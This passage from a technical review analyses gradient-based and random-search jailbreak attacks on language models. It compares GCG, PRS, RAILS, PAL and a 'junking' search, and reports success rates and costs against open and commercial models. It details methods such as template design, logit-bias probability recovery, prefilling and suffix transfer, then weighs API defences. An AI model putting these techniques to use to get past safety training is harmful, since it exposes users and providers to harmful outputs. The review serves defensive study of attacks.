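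The filter blocked every successful prompt from standard PRS and almost every prompt from standard GCG, so the researchers adapted both attacks to it. The adapted GCG shortlists only tokens that keep the prompt under the filter's limit. The adapted PRS draws its tokens from the 100,000 most common word pairs and accepts a change only if it lowers the loss and the new prompt passes the filter.

| Model | PRS, no limit | PRS, with limit | GCG, no limit | GCG, with limit |
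|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 63% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | 96% | 91% | 28% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 80% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 96% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 81% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94% | 91% | 24% | 22% |
| Gemma-7B | 46% | 45% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94% | 91% | 32% | 30% |
| Starling-7B | 96% | 96% | 61% | 56% |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
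| Average | 89% | 82% | 28% | 24% |

PRS won on every model, with and without the limit. All attacks used the same requests and judge, so this is much better evidence than the GCG figures that the original PRS paper took from other work. An attacker with only logprob access and a good template can do better than one who has the weights and runs standard GCG.

However, the study does not isolate the effect of the gradient. PRS kept its template and a prepared starting suffix, and its suffix was 25 tokens long instead of 20. The judge also evaluated replies from up to ten points in each PRS run. Boreiko and colleagues report the total computation for each attack but did not make it equal, and each attack had its own rule for stopping early.

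The results for newer models fit the idea that the template is responsible for much of the gap. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate without the limit fell from 36% to 9%, while PRS's rose from 82% to 95%. If the attacks differed only in how they choose tokens, it would be surprising for one to get so much worse and the other to improve after the same change in safety training. Meta may have made its models more resistant to bare requests followed by gibberish, but not to the kind of instructions in the PRS template.

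In the later study, Gemma-7B resisted PRS best, although Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported 100% attack success on the same model. PRS often made the target token highly probable quite quickly, but the model refused immediately afterwards. This happened only when the model had a safety system prompt. A better optimiser would not have helped, because the search had already achieved its objective.

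The fluency limit affected the two attacks in broadly similar ways. It lowered the average success rate of PRS by 7 points and that of GCG by 4. On the first 50 requests against Llama-2-7B, it also raised the median computation for PRS by about half. Nurlanov and colleagues tested RAILS with a different perplexity filter, strict enough to reject 5% of real user prompts. RAILS had a 38% success rate on Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG, but they had not adapted GCG to the filter, so the comparison probably understates what GCG could do.

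### Other changes that matter as much as the gradient

From the tests on Llama-2-7B, we can roughly compare the effect of the gradient with that of other parts of an attack. The requests and definitions of success differ between the rows below, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Change | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient instead of random candidates | GCG++ | 78% | 88% or 94% |
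| Gradient instead of random candidates | Bare RAILS search and GCG | 42% | 45% |
| Target string matched to the model | GCG, 1,000 steps | 56% | 76% |
| No repeated suffixes, full batches | GCG, 500 steps | 56% | 78% |
| Start from a suffix that worked before | PRS | 50% | 100% |
| Choose the final suffix from the history | RAILS | 42% | 78% |

An attacker who has the weights can combine all of these changes with gradients, and GCG++ shows that the combination works better than either alone.

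The starting suffix matters in related tasks too. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The starting text strongly affected whether the search succeeded, and prompts optimised side by side often ended with very different losses. Cardoso et al. then used beam search to find good starting points before applying gradients. A single long run from one starting suffix is therefore a poor way to compare searches, since a lucky start can easily outweigh any effect of the gradient.

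*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the computation among many short GCG runs and continues only the promising ones. It also uses more than the average loss to choose the final suffixes, because the average can favour suffixes that work only on easy requests. These changes raised the success rates of several GCG-based attacks and made them faster.

Changing the search's objective can improve an attack even when it makes each step much slower. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed target string with an objective based on the meaning of the model's replies. A GCG step with this objective can take 9.4 times as long as an ordinary one, because the program has to generate those replies. The new version still achieved a higher success rate than standard GCG for a given running time.

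## Tests that remove meaning from the prompt or the target

In the matched jailbreak tests, GCG lost little when random tokens replaced its gradient shortlists. But those tests made the search easier, because the prompt contained a readable request and the target string was a reply the model might plausibly give. Two studies from 2026 remove some of this help. The random-target benchmark in *Claudini* drops the request and uses ten random tokens as the target. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) drops the request but keeps a harmful target string. The best-known gradient-free searches did about as badly as guessing on the random targets, but a very simple random search often succeeded on the harmful ones.

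### Why an affirmative opening is an easy target

Refusal training lowers the probability of "Sure", but not to a negligible level, because "Sure" is still a common way to begin a reply. A template can raise that probability. The rest of the target string is easier to elicit because the model can copy most of it from the request.

Suppose a target string has ten tokens, and the model gives the first two a probability of 0.001 each and the other eight 0.8 each. With these invented numbers, the loss is 15.6, or about 1.6 per token, and the first two tokens account for almost 90% of it. Now suppose the target is ten random tokens and the model spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000. Each token then contributes ln 32,000, or about 10.4, for a total loss of about 104. The search also has to raise the probability of all ten tokens, because getting one right does little to make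 the next one likely.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, measured how well a readable prompt works without any search. They told open models to repeat harmful sentences from AdvBench and recorded the average loss per token. They call these figures perplexities, but some are below 1, which is impossible for a perplexity, so they must be logarithms. The loss was 2.5 on Llama-2-7B and 0.25 on Vicuna-7B, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 8% and 78%.

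Cherepanova and Zou then used GCG to build 20-token prompts with no request in them, and counted a success when the model reproduced the target text exactly. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded with 55% of the harmful sentences from AdvBench, 40% of opening sentences from Wikipedia, 29% of news headlines and 20% of sentences from corporate emails. With random strings of tokens as targets, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. On average, the model assigned higher probability to the Wikipedia and AdvBench texts than to the headlines and emails, although Cherepanova and Zou saw no clear trend among individual texts.

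They also tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 60 sentences about the books, this model's average loss per token was 4.28, compared with 3.19 for the original, and GCG's success rate was 36% instead of 66%. Both models were tested on the same sentences, so sentence length can't explain the difference. The extra training could have changed the model in other ways, but the result fits the idea that less likely targets are harder to make a model produce.

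These runs show that the difficulty of the search depends heavily on the target. Because they all used gradients, they don't show whether gradients help more when the target is harder.

### Forcing ten random tokens

*Claudini* benchmarks 33 published methods, with and without gradients. Each target was ten tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary, excluding special tokens. The prompt contained only a 15-token suffix, which each method optimized to make the model output the target. A solution should exist, because 15 tokens can hold the target and a short instruction to repeat it, but no method found one.

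Every method had a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At two operations per parameter per token, scoring one candidate with 25 tokens of suffix and target takes a 7-billion-parameter model about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The budget therefore covers at most about 290,000 candidates, or somewhat fewer once the chat format adds tokens. This is close to the 256,000 candidates in a standard GCG run and far more than the 10,000 iterations PRS allows before it restarts.

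The table shows results with default settings. LSGM, a variant of the corrected-gradient attack from *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples*, had the lowest average loss of any published method before tuning. LLS is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of suffixes and combines and mutates the best ones.

| Method | Uses gradients | Average loss, five models | Loss on Llama-2-7B | Typical probability of a target token on Llama-2-7B |
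|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSGM | Yes | 3.23 | 3.41 | 3.3% |
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 | 4.15 | 1.6% |
| LLS | No | 10.51 | 8.66 | 0.02% |
| PRS | No | 12.33 | 9.82 | 0.005% |
| RAILS | No | 13.01 | 11.11 | 0.001% |
| BEAST | No | 13.58 | Above 11 | Below 0.002% |
| Uniform guessing | No | About 11.8 | 10.4 | 0.003% |

The last column and the row for uniform guessing depend on the losses being averages per token. The paper's formula sums the loss over the target tokens, but its pseudocode divides that sum by the number of tokens, and only an average fits the results. If the 9.82 for PRS were a sum over ten tokens, PRS would have raised each random token to a typical probability of about 37%, which is implausible for one of the worst-ranked methods.

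PRS therefore did only slightly better than uniform guessing on Llama 2, while RAILS and BEAST did worse. Averaged over the five models, all three did worse. They may still have made progress, because a trained model gives high probability to certain reply openings and much less than an equal share to most random tokens. On Gemma-7B, RAILS finished with a loss of 17.37, compared with about 12.5 for uniform guessing over Gemma's 256,000 tokens. A search could lower the loss a long way and still finish above the uniform figure.

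GCG did not solve the task either. At a probability of 1.6% per token, the chance of sampling all ten tokens in order is negligible. The benchmark shows which searches lower a difficult loss fastest, but none of them produced a successful attack.

Comparing RAILS with GCG comes closest to a controlled test, since the RAILS search is much like GCG with random candidates. The bare RAILS search nearly matched GCG in the jailbreak ablation on Llama-2-7B, but with random targets on the same model, RAILS finished with a loss almost 7 units per token higher than GCG's. One reason may be that RAILS, unlike PRS, can move to a worse suffix. If improvements are rare, most batches of random candidates will contain none, and the search will keep moving to worse suffixes. That would also fit the somewhat better result for PRS.

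BEAST's poor result is less surprising, because there is no reason to expect likely continuations of the user's text to make an arbitrary string of tokens more probable.

Using gradients did not guarantee good results. COLD-Attack and Reg-Relax, which use gradients to search a continuous space and then convert the result into tokens, averaged 17.77 and 16.48, worse than every gradient-free method in the table. Other continuous methods did nearly as well as GCG, so the details of the search also matter.

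### What the benchmark stripped out and left untuned

To compare optimisers, *Claudini* removed anything designed specifically for jailbreaking. PRS lost its template, its prepared starting suffixes and the judge that decides when to stop. Its objective also changed, from the probability of the first token to the loss over the whole target. These parts accounted for much of its success in the original tests. The paper warns that a method with a poor rank here is "not necessarily a weak method". Andriushchenko, one of the creators of PRS, is also a senior author of *Claudini*, so hostility to PRS is unlikely to explain its low rank.

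The ranking on random targets doesn't carry over neatly to jailbreaks, even among gradient-based methods. GCG++ clearly beat GCG on Llama-2-7B with an affirmative target string, but on random targets it averaged 6.83, much worse than GCG's 4.43. Part of its advantage with the affirmative string came from matching the target to the model's usual format, which can't help when the target is random.

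The researchers also tuned only the 25 methods with the lowest average loss at default settings, using Qwen-2.5-7B. Among the gradient-free methods, PRS, RAILS and BEAST appear to have ranked just too low to qualify. The researchers then tested the 12 best tuned versions on new targets, and all 12 used gradients. LLS was tuned but was not among them. Choosing methods by their default results is a sensible way to save computing time, but it left out the methods whose defaults suited the task worst.

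Tuning might have improved PRS in particular. PRS replaces several adjacent tokens at once, which is a large change to a 15-token suffix, and replacing one at a time might have worked better.

Tuning probably can't explain the whole gap, because it lowered GCG's average loss by about 1.2, whereas PRS trailed untuned GCG by 7.9. Tuning also doesn't always help. It lowered the loss of ADC, another gradient-based method, from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen, the model used for tuning, but raised it from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2. ADC's average loss over the five models rose from 4.47 to 6.03.

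### A harmful target string without a request

In the task Rando and Vaiter call "junking", the attacker submits a string of meaningless tokens as the entire user message and tries to get a harmful answer on a chosen subject. They took their target strings from 50 AdvBench requests. Each target still names the harmful subject, but the prompt has no meaningful connection to it.

Their search resembles PRS, but it changes one token at a time and goes through the positions in order.

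1. Start with 100 tokens, all of them exclamation marks.
2. At the current position, draw five random replacements from the whole vocabulary.
3. Run the model on all five candidates and compute the loss of the full target string.
4. Keep the best candidate if its loss is lower than the current one. Otherwise change nothing.
5. Move to the next position, returning to the first after the last.

The search stops after 100,000 evaluations, which takes 20,000 steps. It visits each position 200 times and tries about 1,000 random tokens there in total, roughly 3% of Llama 2's vocabulary. Despite this sparse sampling, the average loss fell almost to zero within about 10,000 steps on every model. For most targets, the final reply began with text very close to the target string.

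The researchers collected the model's replies throughout each run and had Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model from Google, score them for harmfulness and for staying on the subject of the target. An attack counted as a success only if its best reply scored 10 out of 10 on both.

| Model | Attack success rate | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 33,536 |
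| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 18,272 |

The number of evaluations varied greatly between targets, with standard deviations of 28,000 to 35,000. A run counted as a success if any reply in it was fully harmful, which is a lenient standard. Even so, a random search with no request, template or prepared starting suffix succeeded on more than half of the targets on each model.

### Is junking harder than an ordinary suffix attack?

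Rando and Vaiter conclude that junking is harder because PRS reached 100% on the same requests with far fewer evaluations. But Andriushchenko and colleagues needed self-transfer to reach 100% on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Without it, they reached 50% on Llama 2, compared with 62% for junking, and 84% on Gemma, compared with 52%. The two studies also used different judges, search budgets and objectives. On Llama 2, much of the apparent advantage of an ordinary suffix attack could therefore come from starting with a suffix that already works.

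The prompt-length tests are better evidence that a readable request helps. The researchers tried prompts of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tokens with half the usual budget, and chose 100 because it gave the closest match to the target strings. The loss was slightly lower at 200 tokens, but the replies matched the targets less well on some models. Suffix attacks usually need only 20 to 25 tokens because the readable request already specifies the topic of the reply. Without it, the search seems to need many more tokens to supply that information.

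The junk prompts were also extremely improbable as text. Rando and Vaiter compared their perplexity with that of 3,000 conversations between users and GPT-4, and the two distributions were clearly separate. Prompts that produced harmful answers were about as improbable as prompts that produced only the right opening. A perplexity filter should therefore stop this attack easily, and Rando and Vaiter do not present it as a realistic threat.

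They also take the high perplexity as evidence that these strings are "natural backdoors", triggers that arose accidentally during training. This inference is much weaker, because a string of uniformly random tokens will be improbable whether or not it triggers anything. Cherepanova and Zou found that their GCG prompts had almost the same log-perplexity as random strings of the same length (11.7 compared with 11.6). The perplexity results show that a filter could detect junk prompts, but they provide little evidence about why the prompts work.

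### When are gradients worth having?

Junking shows that random search can work without a readable prompt. Gradients might still help there, since Rando and Vaiter did not run GCG. The closest gradient-based results come from Cherepanova and Zou, who used shorter prompts and required an exact match. The table compares these studies with the ablation by Nurlanov and colleagues, all on Llama-2-7B.

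| Study | Meaning in the prompt | Likelihood of the target | Tokens searched | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Harmful request | Highest: an affirmative opening that fits the request | 20 | Success: random 42%, GCG 45% |
| Rando and Vaiter | None | Lower: the same kind of opening, without the request | 100 | Success: random 62%, GCG not tested |
| Cherepanova and Zou | None | Lower: a harmful sentence | 20 | Success: GCG 55%, random not tested |
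| *Claudini* | None | Lowest: ten random tokens | 15 | Loss per token: RAILS 11.11, GCG 4.15 |

The earlier calculation suggested that a gradient shortlist matters most when useful replacements are rare, which could explain all four rows. A search budget that is enough for one target can then be far too small for another. Under that calculation's invented shares, the benchmark's 290,000 candidates would contain about 2,900 improvements if one random replacement in a hundred lowered the loss, but only 29 if one in ten thousand did.

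With random targets, useful replacements could be especially rare if they work by copying the target's tokens into the suffix. A model is more likely to output a token that already appears in its prompt, so copying is an obvious way to make progress. Only ten of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens belong to the target, so a random draw picks one of them about 0.03% of the time. That is roughly 90 draws in the whole budget, and many of them will put the token in the wrong position. A gradient can compare every token in the vocabulary at once and might rank these ten near the top, but these papers don't test whether it does. Cherepanova and Zou found that GCG's prompts contained about two tokens from the target on average, but prompts with more of them were not significantly more successful. Their targets were readable text, for which hints about the subject may work as well as copying.

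The results by model partly support this idea. Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large as Llama 2's, so random draws should find the target's tokens an eighth as often. RAILS's loss was about 12 higher than GCG's on each of the two Gemma models and 7 higher on Llama 2. However, it was only 5 higher on Qwen, whose vocabulary is nearly five times as large as Llama 2's. GCG did badly on Qwen, with a loss of 7.62, so the gradient may have been less informative there.

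This suggests that gradients help on a hard target only if they can identify the rare replacements that work. In the matched test on SecAlign, GCG usually failed, and random shortlists did about as well as gradient-based ones. Useful replacements were presumably rare in that test too, but the gradient apparently couldn't identify them.

Researchers could test this directly with little compute. At each GCG step, they could record the share of candidates that lower the loss, then do the same for random candidates from the same suffix. If the explanation is right, the two shares should be similar when the target is an affirmative opening and far apart when it is random tokens. The benchmark could also include GCG with random shortlists, so that the other differences between GCG and RAILS don't affect the comparison.

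### Suffix length as a rival explanation

Length could explain why random search succeeded in the junking study and failed in the random-target study, since the junking prompts had 100 tokens and the random-target suffixes only 15. A longer prompt has more positions to change, and so more ways to reach the target. When Cherepanova and Zou extended their prompts from 20 to 30 tokens, GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

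Longer prompts may also make a search less fragile. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of their successful 20-token prompts. In the 100-token junk prompts, single replacements rarely raised the loss by much, which Rando and Vaiter take to mean that no one token was essential. But they measured only the best of the five replacements tried at each step, so a typical replacement may have raised the loss more. If longer prompts do depend less on any single token, random changes will be less likely to undo earlier progress, and a search without gradients should benefit most.

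Length can't be the only factor, because Cherepanova and Zou found that, at the default prompt length of 20 tokens, GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 55% for harmful sentences to below 3% for random strings. It is not known whether a longer suffix would let random search match GCG on random targets. Running both the junking search and GCG on those targets with 100 tokens would answer that.

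## What commercial APIs reveal to an attacker

Most of the searches described so far ran on open models, where an attacker can read any probability. With a closed model, the possible searches depend on what the provider's API returns. In tests on services from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, hiding probabilities prevented direct random search, but suffixes found on other models still worked on several targets.

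### Random search on GPT models

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran PRS against OpenAI's models through an API that listed the logprobs of only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. The search could therefore score a suffix only if "Sure" was on the list. They found it easy to get "Sure" listed, because a prompt that asks for a particular opening usually makes that opening probable enough.

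| Model | Standard template alone | Custom template alone | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not used | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not used | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 72% | 100% (custom template) |

GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest case of logprobs helping an attacker. The template alone worked on 14 of the 50 requests, and the search raised that to 48 (96%). The best earlier result the researchers cite, on a different set of requests, is 59% for TAP, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request.

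On GPT-4o, the standard template failed on every request, and adding random search made no significant difference. The researchers then wrote a custom template and split it between the system prompt and the user's message. This template alone worked on 36 requests, and adding random search succeeded on the remaining 14. As with R2D2, rewriting the prompt contributed more than the search did, and the logprobs were of little use until the researchers had a prompt that nearly worked.

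The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no search. The researchers had developed the template on that model, one rule at a time, so the attack's 100% success rate partly reflects tuning to the target. An attacker with text-only access could have developed the template the same way.

### When identical queries return different scores

Random search works best when the same prompt always gets the same score. OpenAI's API did not guarantee this. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, using settings meant to make its output repeatable, and the logprob of the first token still varied.

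Hayase and colleagues measured the variation on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model that continues raw text. For one prompt and an eight-token target string, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068 over 1,000 queries. If the current suffix has a true logprob of −3.00 and a candidate has −2.95, one reading of each ranks them correctly about 70% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and roughly normal. For an improvement of 0.3, this rises to more than 99%. Noise of this size makes small improvements hard to detect, which probably matters most late in a search, when large ones have become rare.

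A reading that is too high by chance can also slow the search. If the program records −2.85 for a suffix whose true logprob is −3.00, it will usually reject a later candidate at −2.90, even though it is better. Measuring the current suffix again would fix the error, but halving the noise by averaging takes four times as many queries.

The noise did little to protect these models. The best and worst suffixes on the list kept by Hayase and colleagues usually differed by at least 3, more than 40 times the standard deviation, so the researchers took no precautions against the noise. When they ran their successful prompts a second time, about 90% produced the target string again. PRS still reached 96% on GPT-4 Turbo and 100% on GPT-4o, although Andriushchenko and colleagues say the noise made the search less effective.

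### OpenAI's changes in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI changed what its API returned three times in about six months.

| Date | Change | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Around September 2023 | Withdrew logprobs for tokens in the prompt | Attackers could no longer score a whole target string directly |
| December 2023 | Offered logprobs for output tokens | Made PRS and PAL possible on chat models |
| March 2024 | Stopped logit bias from affecting the reported logprobs | Broke the scoring methods of PAL and GCQ, but not PRS |

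Before the first change, an attacker could include the target string in the prompt and read the probabilities of all its tokens at once. After it, they had to reconstruct the string's score from the output, one token at a time.

The logit bias setting raises or lowers the chance of chosen tokens, and a developer might use it to ban a word. An attacker could use it to raise an unlikely target token into the short list of tokens the API reports, then correct for the added bias to recover the token's original probability. Sitawarin and colleagues needed two queries per target token. With an 18-token target string and 32 candidates, each step would have taken 1,152 queries, so their budget of 25,000 would have allowed only 21 steps. They made PAL practical by dropping a candidate as soon as the model's reply departed from the target string.

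According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the March 2024 change made both PAL and GCQ ineffective against OpenAI's models. Hayase and colleagues agree that GCQ, their own method, became obsolete, but add that in May 2024 an attacker could still infer the hidden values with a slower and much more expensive procedure. PRS was unaffected because its template gets "Sure" onto the list without logit bias.

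According to Sitawarin and colleagues, in early 2024 Cohere returned logprobs for the whole vocabulary, Google's PaLM 2 returned them for both input and output tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

### What an attack cost

PAL succeeded on 74% of requests against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at an estimated average of $0.88 per success. Without fine-tuning the surrogate, it succeeded on 70% at $0.53 per success. The June 2023 version was easier to attack, and PAL without fine-tuning succeeded on 78% at $0.24 per success. These estimates include API charges and the cost of renting a processor for the surrogate.

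The averages seem to cover only successful attacks, but an attacker would also pay for the failures. A failed attack could use all 25,000 queries and cost about $1.60 in API charges. Including failures would raise the $0.88 average to about $1.44, which is still very cheap.

TAP, which needs only the text of the replies, had a 58% success rate on the November version at $1.68 per success. PAL, which uses logprobs and a surrogate model, scored 16 points higher at about half the cost. The gap was much larger on Llama-2-7B, where PAL reached 48% and TAP only 4%, though TAP's result was judged by a slightly different criterion. Exposing logprobs probably adds the most risk when a model already resists reworded requests.

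The attack by Hayase and colleagues was also cheap, although it had the harder task of making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output exact harmful strings. It succeeded on 79.6% of strings with a limit of 10 cents each, and on 86% with a limit of 20 cents. Most failures were on strings too long to fit in the 20-token prompt. The researchers retried 39 of these with a 40-token prompt and a higher budget, and all 39 succeeded at an average cost of $0.41.

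### Suffixes found on one company's model and used on another's

Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run random search on Claude models because the models returned no logprobs. Instead, they sent Claude the template with a suffix that PRS had found on GPT-4 Turbo and sampled several replies. They also tried prefilling the start of the reply.

| Model | Template with suffix from GPT-4 Turbo | Template with prefilled reply |
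|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% (many errors by the judge) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

The same transfer approach broke Claude 3 Sonnet on every request and Claude 3 Opus on none, though both models came from the same company and generation. Zero successes out of 50 for Opus is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

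Hiding logprobs may well have protected Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, since an attacker could not refine a failed suffix on the model itself. Outside researchers could not confirm this, because they could not run a direct search on those two models. Hiding logprobs made almost no difference for the other four models, because OpenAI's API had supplied the information needed to find the suffix. A provider's exposure therefore depends partly on what its competitors' APIs return.

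The template probably explains much of the success of these transfers. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a success rate of only 4% for GCG on Claude 2.0. Hayase and colleagues report that in the original GCG experiments, suffixes found on Vicuna worked on 46% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% of requests to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but only 2% of requests to Claude.

### Writing the start of the reply

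A suffix search uses thousands of queries to make a model begin its reply with the target string. Prefilling puts the string there directly, so no search is necessary. On Claude 2.0, no request needed more than ten attempts. Claude 2.1 was the most resistant and took up to 100 attempts. GPT-4, acting as the judge, wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as harmful, so that model's 100% attack success rate is too high.

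Prefilling alone would probably not have worked this well, since it raised the success rate only a little when Zhu and colleagues tried it on open models. The attack on Claude also used repeated attempts and the template, which contained instructions for how to continue. Still, offering prefilling while hiding logprobs gave attackers the result they would have used logprobs to reach.

### Suffixes found on open models

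An attacker doesn't need any provider's logprobs if suffixes found on open models transfer. Nurlanov and colleagues tested this with a version of RAILS that searches on several open models at once. Each model tokenizes the candidate text with its own tokenizer and computes its own loss. The program then adds the losses, giving more weight to models that still refuse.

Dropping the gradient helps even an attacker who has all the weights, because a search that only compares losses can cover models with different tokenizers. Attackers usually have to limit a gradient-based search to models that share a tokenizer, since a token gradient ranks the tokens of one vocabulary.

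| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

No single set of suffixes achieved all three of the paper's main results, which are 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini and 22% on GPT-4 Turbo. The first two come from the group with Llama 2, and the third from the group with Llama 3. The percentages again fit a test of 41 requests, so the 22% would be nine successes, compared with five for the Llama 2 group and eight (19.5%) for suffixes transferred from GCG. There is therefore no clear evidence that RAILS transfers better than GCG to GPT-4 Turbo. RAILS has a much larger lead on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where GCG reached 53.5%, and on Gemini, where GCG reached 12.5%. RAILS could try up to 20 suffixes per request,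 which probably explains some of that lead.

Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that their suffixes transfer mainly because they searched across different tokenizers, but their own results complicate this explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a vocabulary, and Llama 3's vocabulary contains essentially all of its tokens. If matching tokenizers were the main factor, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 should have helped on both GPT models. The swap raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo by 10 points but lowered it on GPT-3.5 Turbo by 22. Similarities in safety training or other training data may matter as much.

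Suffix length also affected transfer. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used for the search, while those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models. A long suffix may fit one model's quirks too closely.

### What the APIs return in late 2026

The models in these tests are old. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists every Claude model in the table above as retired, and the success rates are not estimates for their replacements. The providers have also changed their APIs since the tests, mostly by returning less information.

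Anthropic still offers no logprobs, and *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main API, has no option for requesting them. Prefilling, which means supplying the start of the model's reply, is nearly gone too. According to *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests that use it. Of the older models, Haiku 4.5 is still active, and Opus 4.5 will run until 22 January 2027. The documentation gives no reason for the change, so it is not evidence that Anthropic restricted prefilling for safety.

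Google stopped offering logprobs on its newest Gemini models about a year after announcing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that developers could get logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In 2026 users reported errors. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the system was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer return logprobs. Reports about Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, wrote that they had stopped working "on 2.5 too".

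OpenAI's position on logprobs is less clear. Its *Create chat completion* reference warns that available settings vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user notes that no reasoning model has offered logprobs since o1-preview, the first of them. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 can run with reasoning turned off, and users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got some logprobs from them that way. Several of these models returned a server error when users asked for alternatives to the chosen token, which looks more like a fault than a policy.

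There is less evidence about the newest models. EvoLink, which resells access to other providers' models, lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models whose reasoning can't be turned off. If OpenAI still refuses to return logprobs whenever a model reasons, neither model provides them.

Reasoning would make random search harder even if the API returned logprobs. The probability of "Sure" at the start of the visible reply depends on the reasoning before it, and the model samples new reasoning for each query. Two readings for the same suffix could differ by much more than the 0.068 that Hayase and colleagues measured.

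### What developers lose when logprobs disappear

Logprobs have ordinary uses, which developers lose when an API withholds them. One developer in the OpenAI thread had used them to estimate how reliable answers drawn from retrieved documents were, and had to remove this check after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The code in one of the Google threads uses Gemini as a classifier, where the probability of a label can show which cases a person should review. Dong also recommends logprobs for seeing which alternatives were likely.

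Prefilling also had uses for developers. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, suggested it for skipping introductory text, producing data in a fixed format and keeping a model in a role. Anthropic now directs developers to structured outputs, which make a reply follow a format they specify. They replace the most common technical use of prefilling without letting the user write an affirmative opening for the reply.

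Logprobs have no equally good replacement, but many developers don't need the full list. A confidence score for an answer requires only the logprobs of the tokens the model wrote, so an API could return those and leave out the alternatives.

### Withholding or coarsening logprobs

If an API reported probabilities only for the chosen tokens, PRS would lose its usual score, because the attacker could see the probability of "Sure" only after the model had begun to choose it. The attacker could still learn something from the probability of whichever token the model chose. If the model opens with "I" and the reported probability falls from 0.99 to 0.6, all other openings together have gained 0.39. The attacker would not know how much of that belongs to "Sure", so the drop would guide the search less well than the usual score.

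Shortening the list is a weaker measure. Limits of 5 and 20 tokens did not stop PAL or PRS, because attackers used logit bias or a template to get their target token onto the list. Any limit has to account for the API's other settings. OpenAI's change in March 2024 is the best evidence that closing such a gap can disable a published attack.

Rounding might hurt the search more. Suppose "Sure" starts at a logprob of −11.5 and the API rounds to the nearest 0.5. The rounded logprob could increase at most 23 times, and PRS would discard any improvement too small to change it. A developer who only wants to separate confident answers from doubtful ones could probably still use the rounded values, at least for probabilities that are not close to 1.

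Withholding logprobs completely is the defence with the most evidence behind it, though that evidence is mixed. It prevents direct search with logprobs, and may have protected Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus against suffixes. It doesn't stop templates that work on their own, reworded requests or suffixes that transfer. Sitawarin and colleagues describe it as a simple measure that disadvantages users, and note that TAP would still work. Defences against transfer are also not enough alone because, as Hayase and colleagues point out, an attacker who can query the target for scores doesn't need transfer.

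### Adding noise

The variation in OpenAI's API did not stop PRS, but a provider could deliberately add more noise as a defence. With noise of standard deviation 1, an attacker would have to average about 216 readings to match the precision of a single reading in Hayase and colleagues' test. A search of 10,000 candidates would then take more than two million queries.

Noise of this size would be a serious obstacle to an attacker, but it typically changes a reported probability by a factor of about 2.7. A developer could still learn something from averages over many answers, but not from the score for one answer. An attacker could also accept less precision and look only for large improvements. Withholding the alternatives seems better because it leaves the most useful numbers intact.

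### Limiting and watching queries

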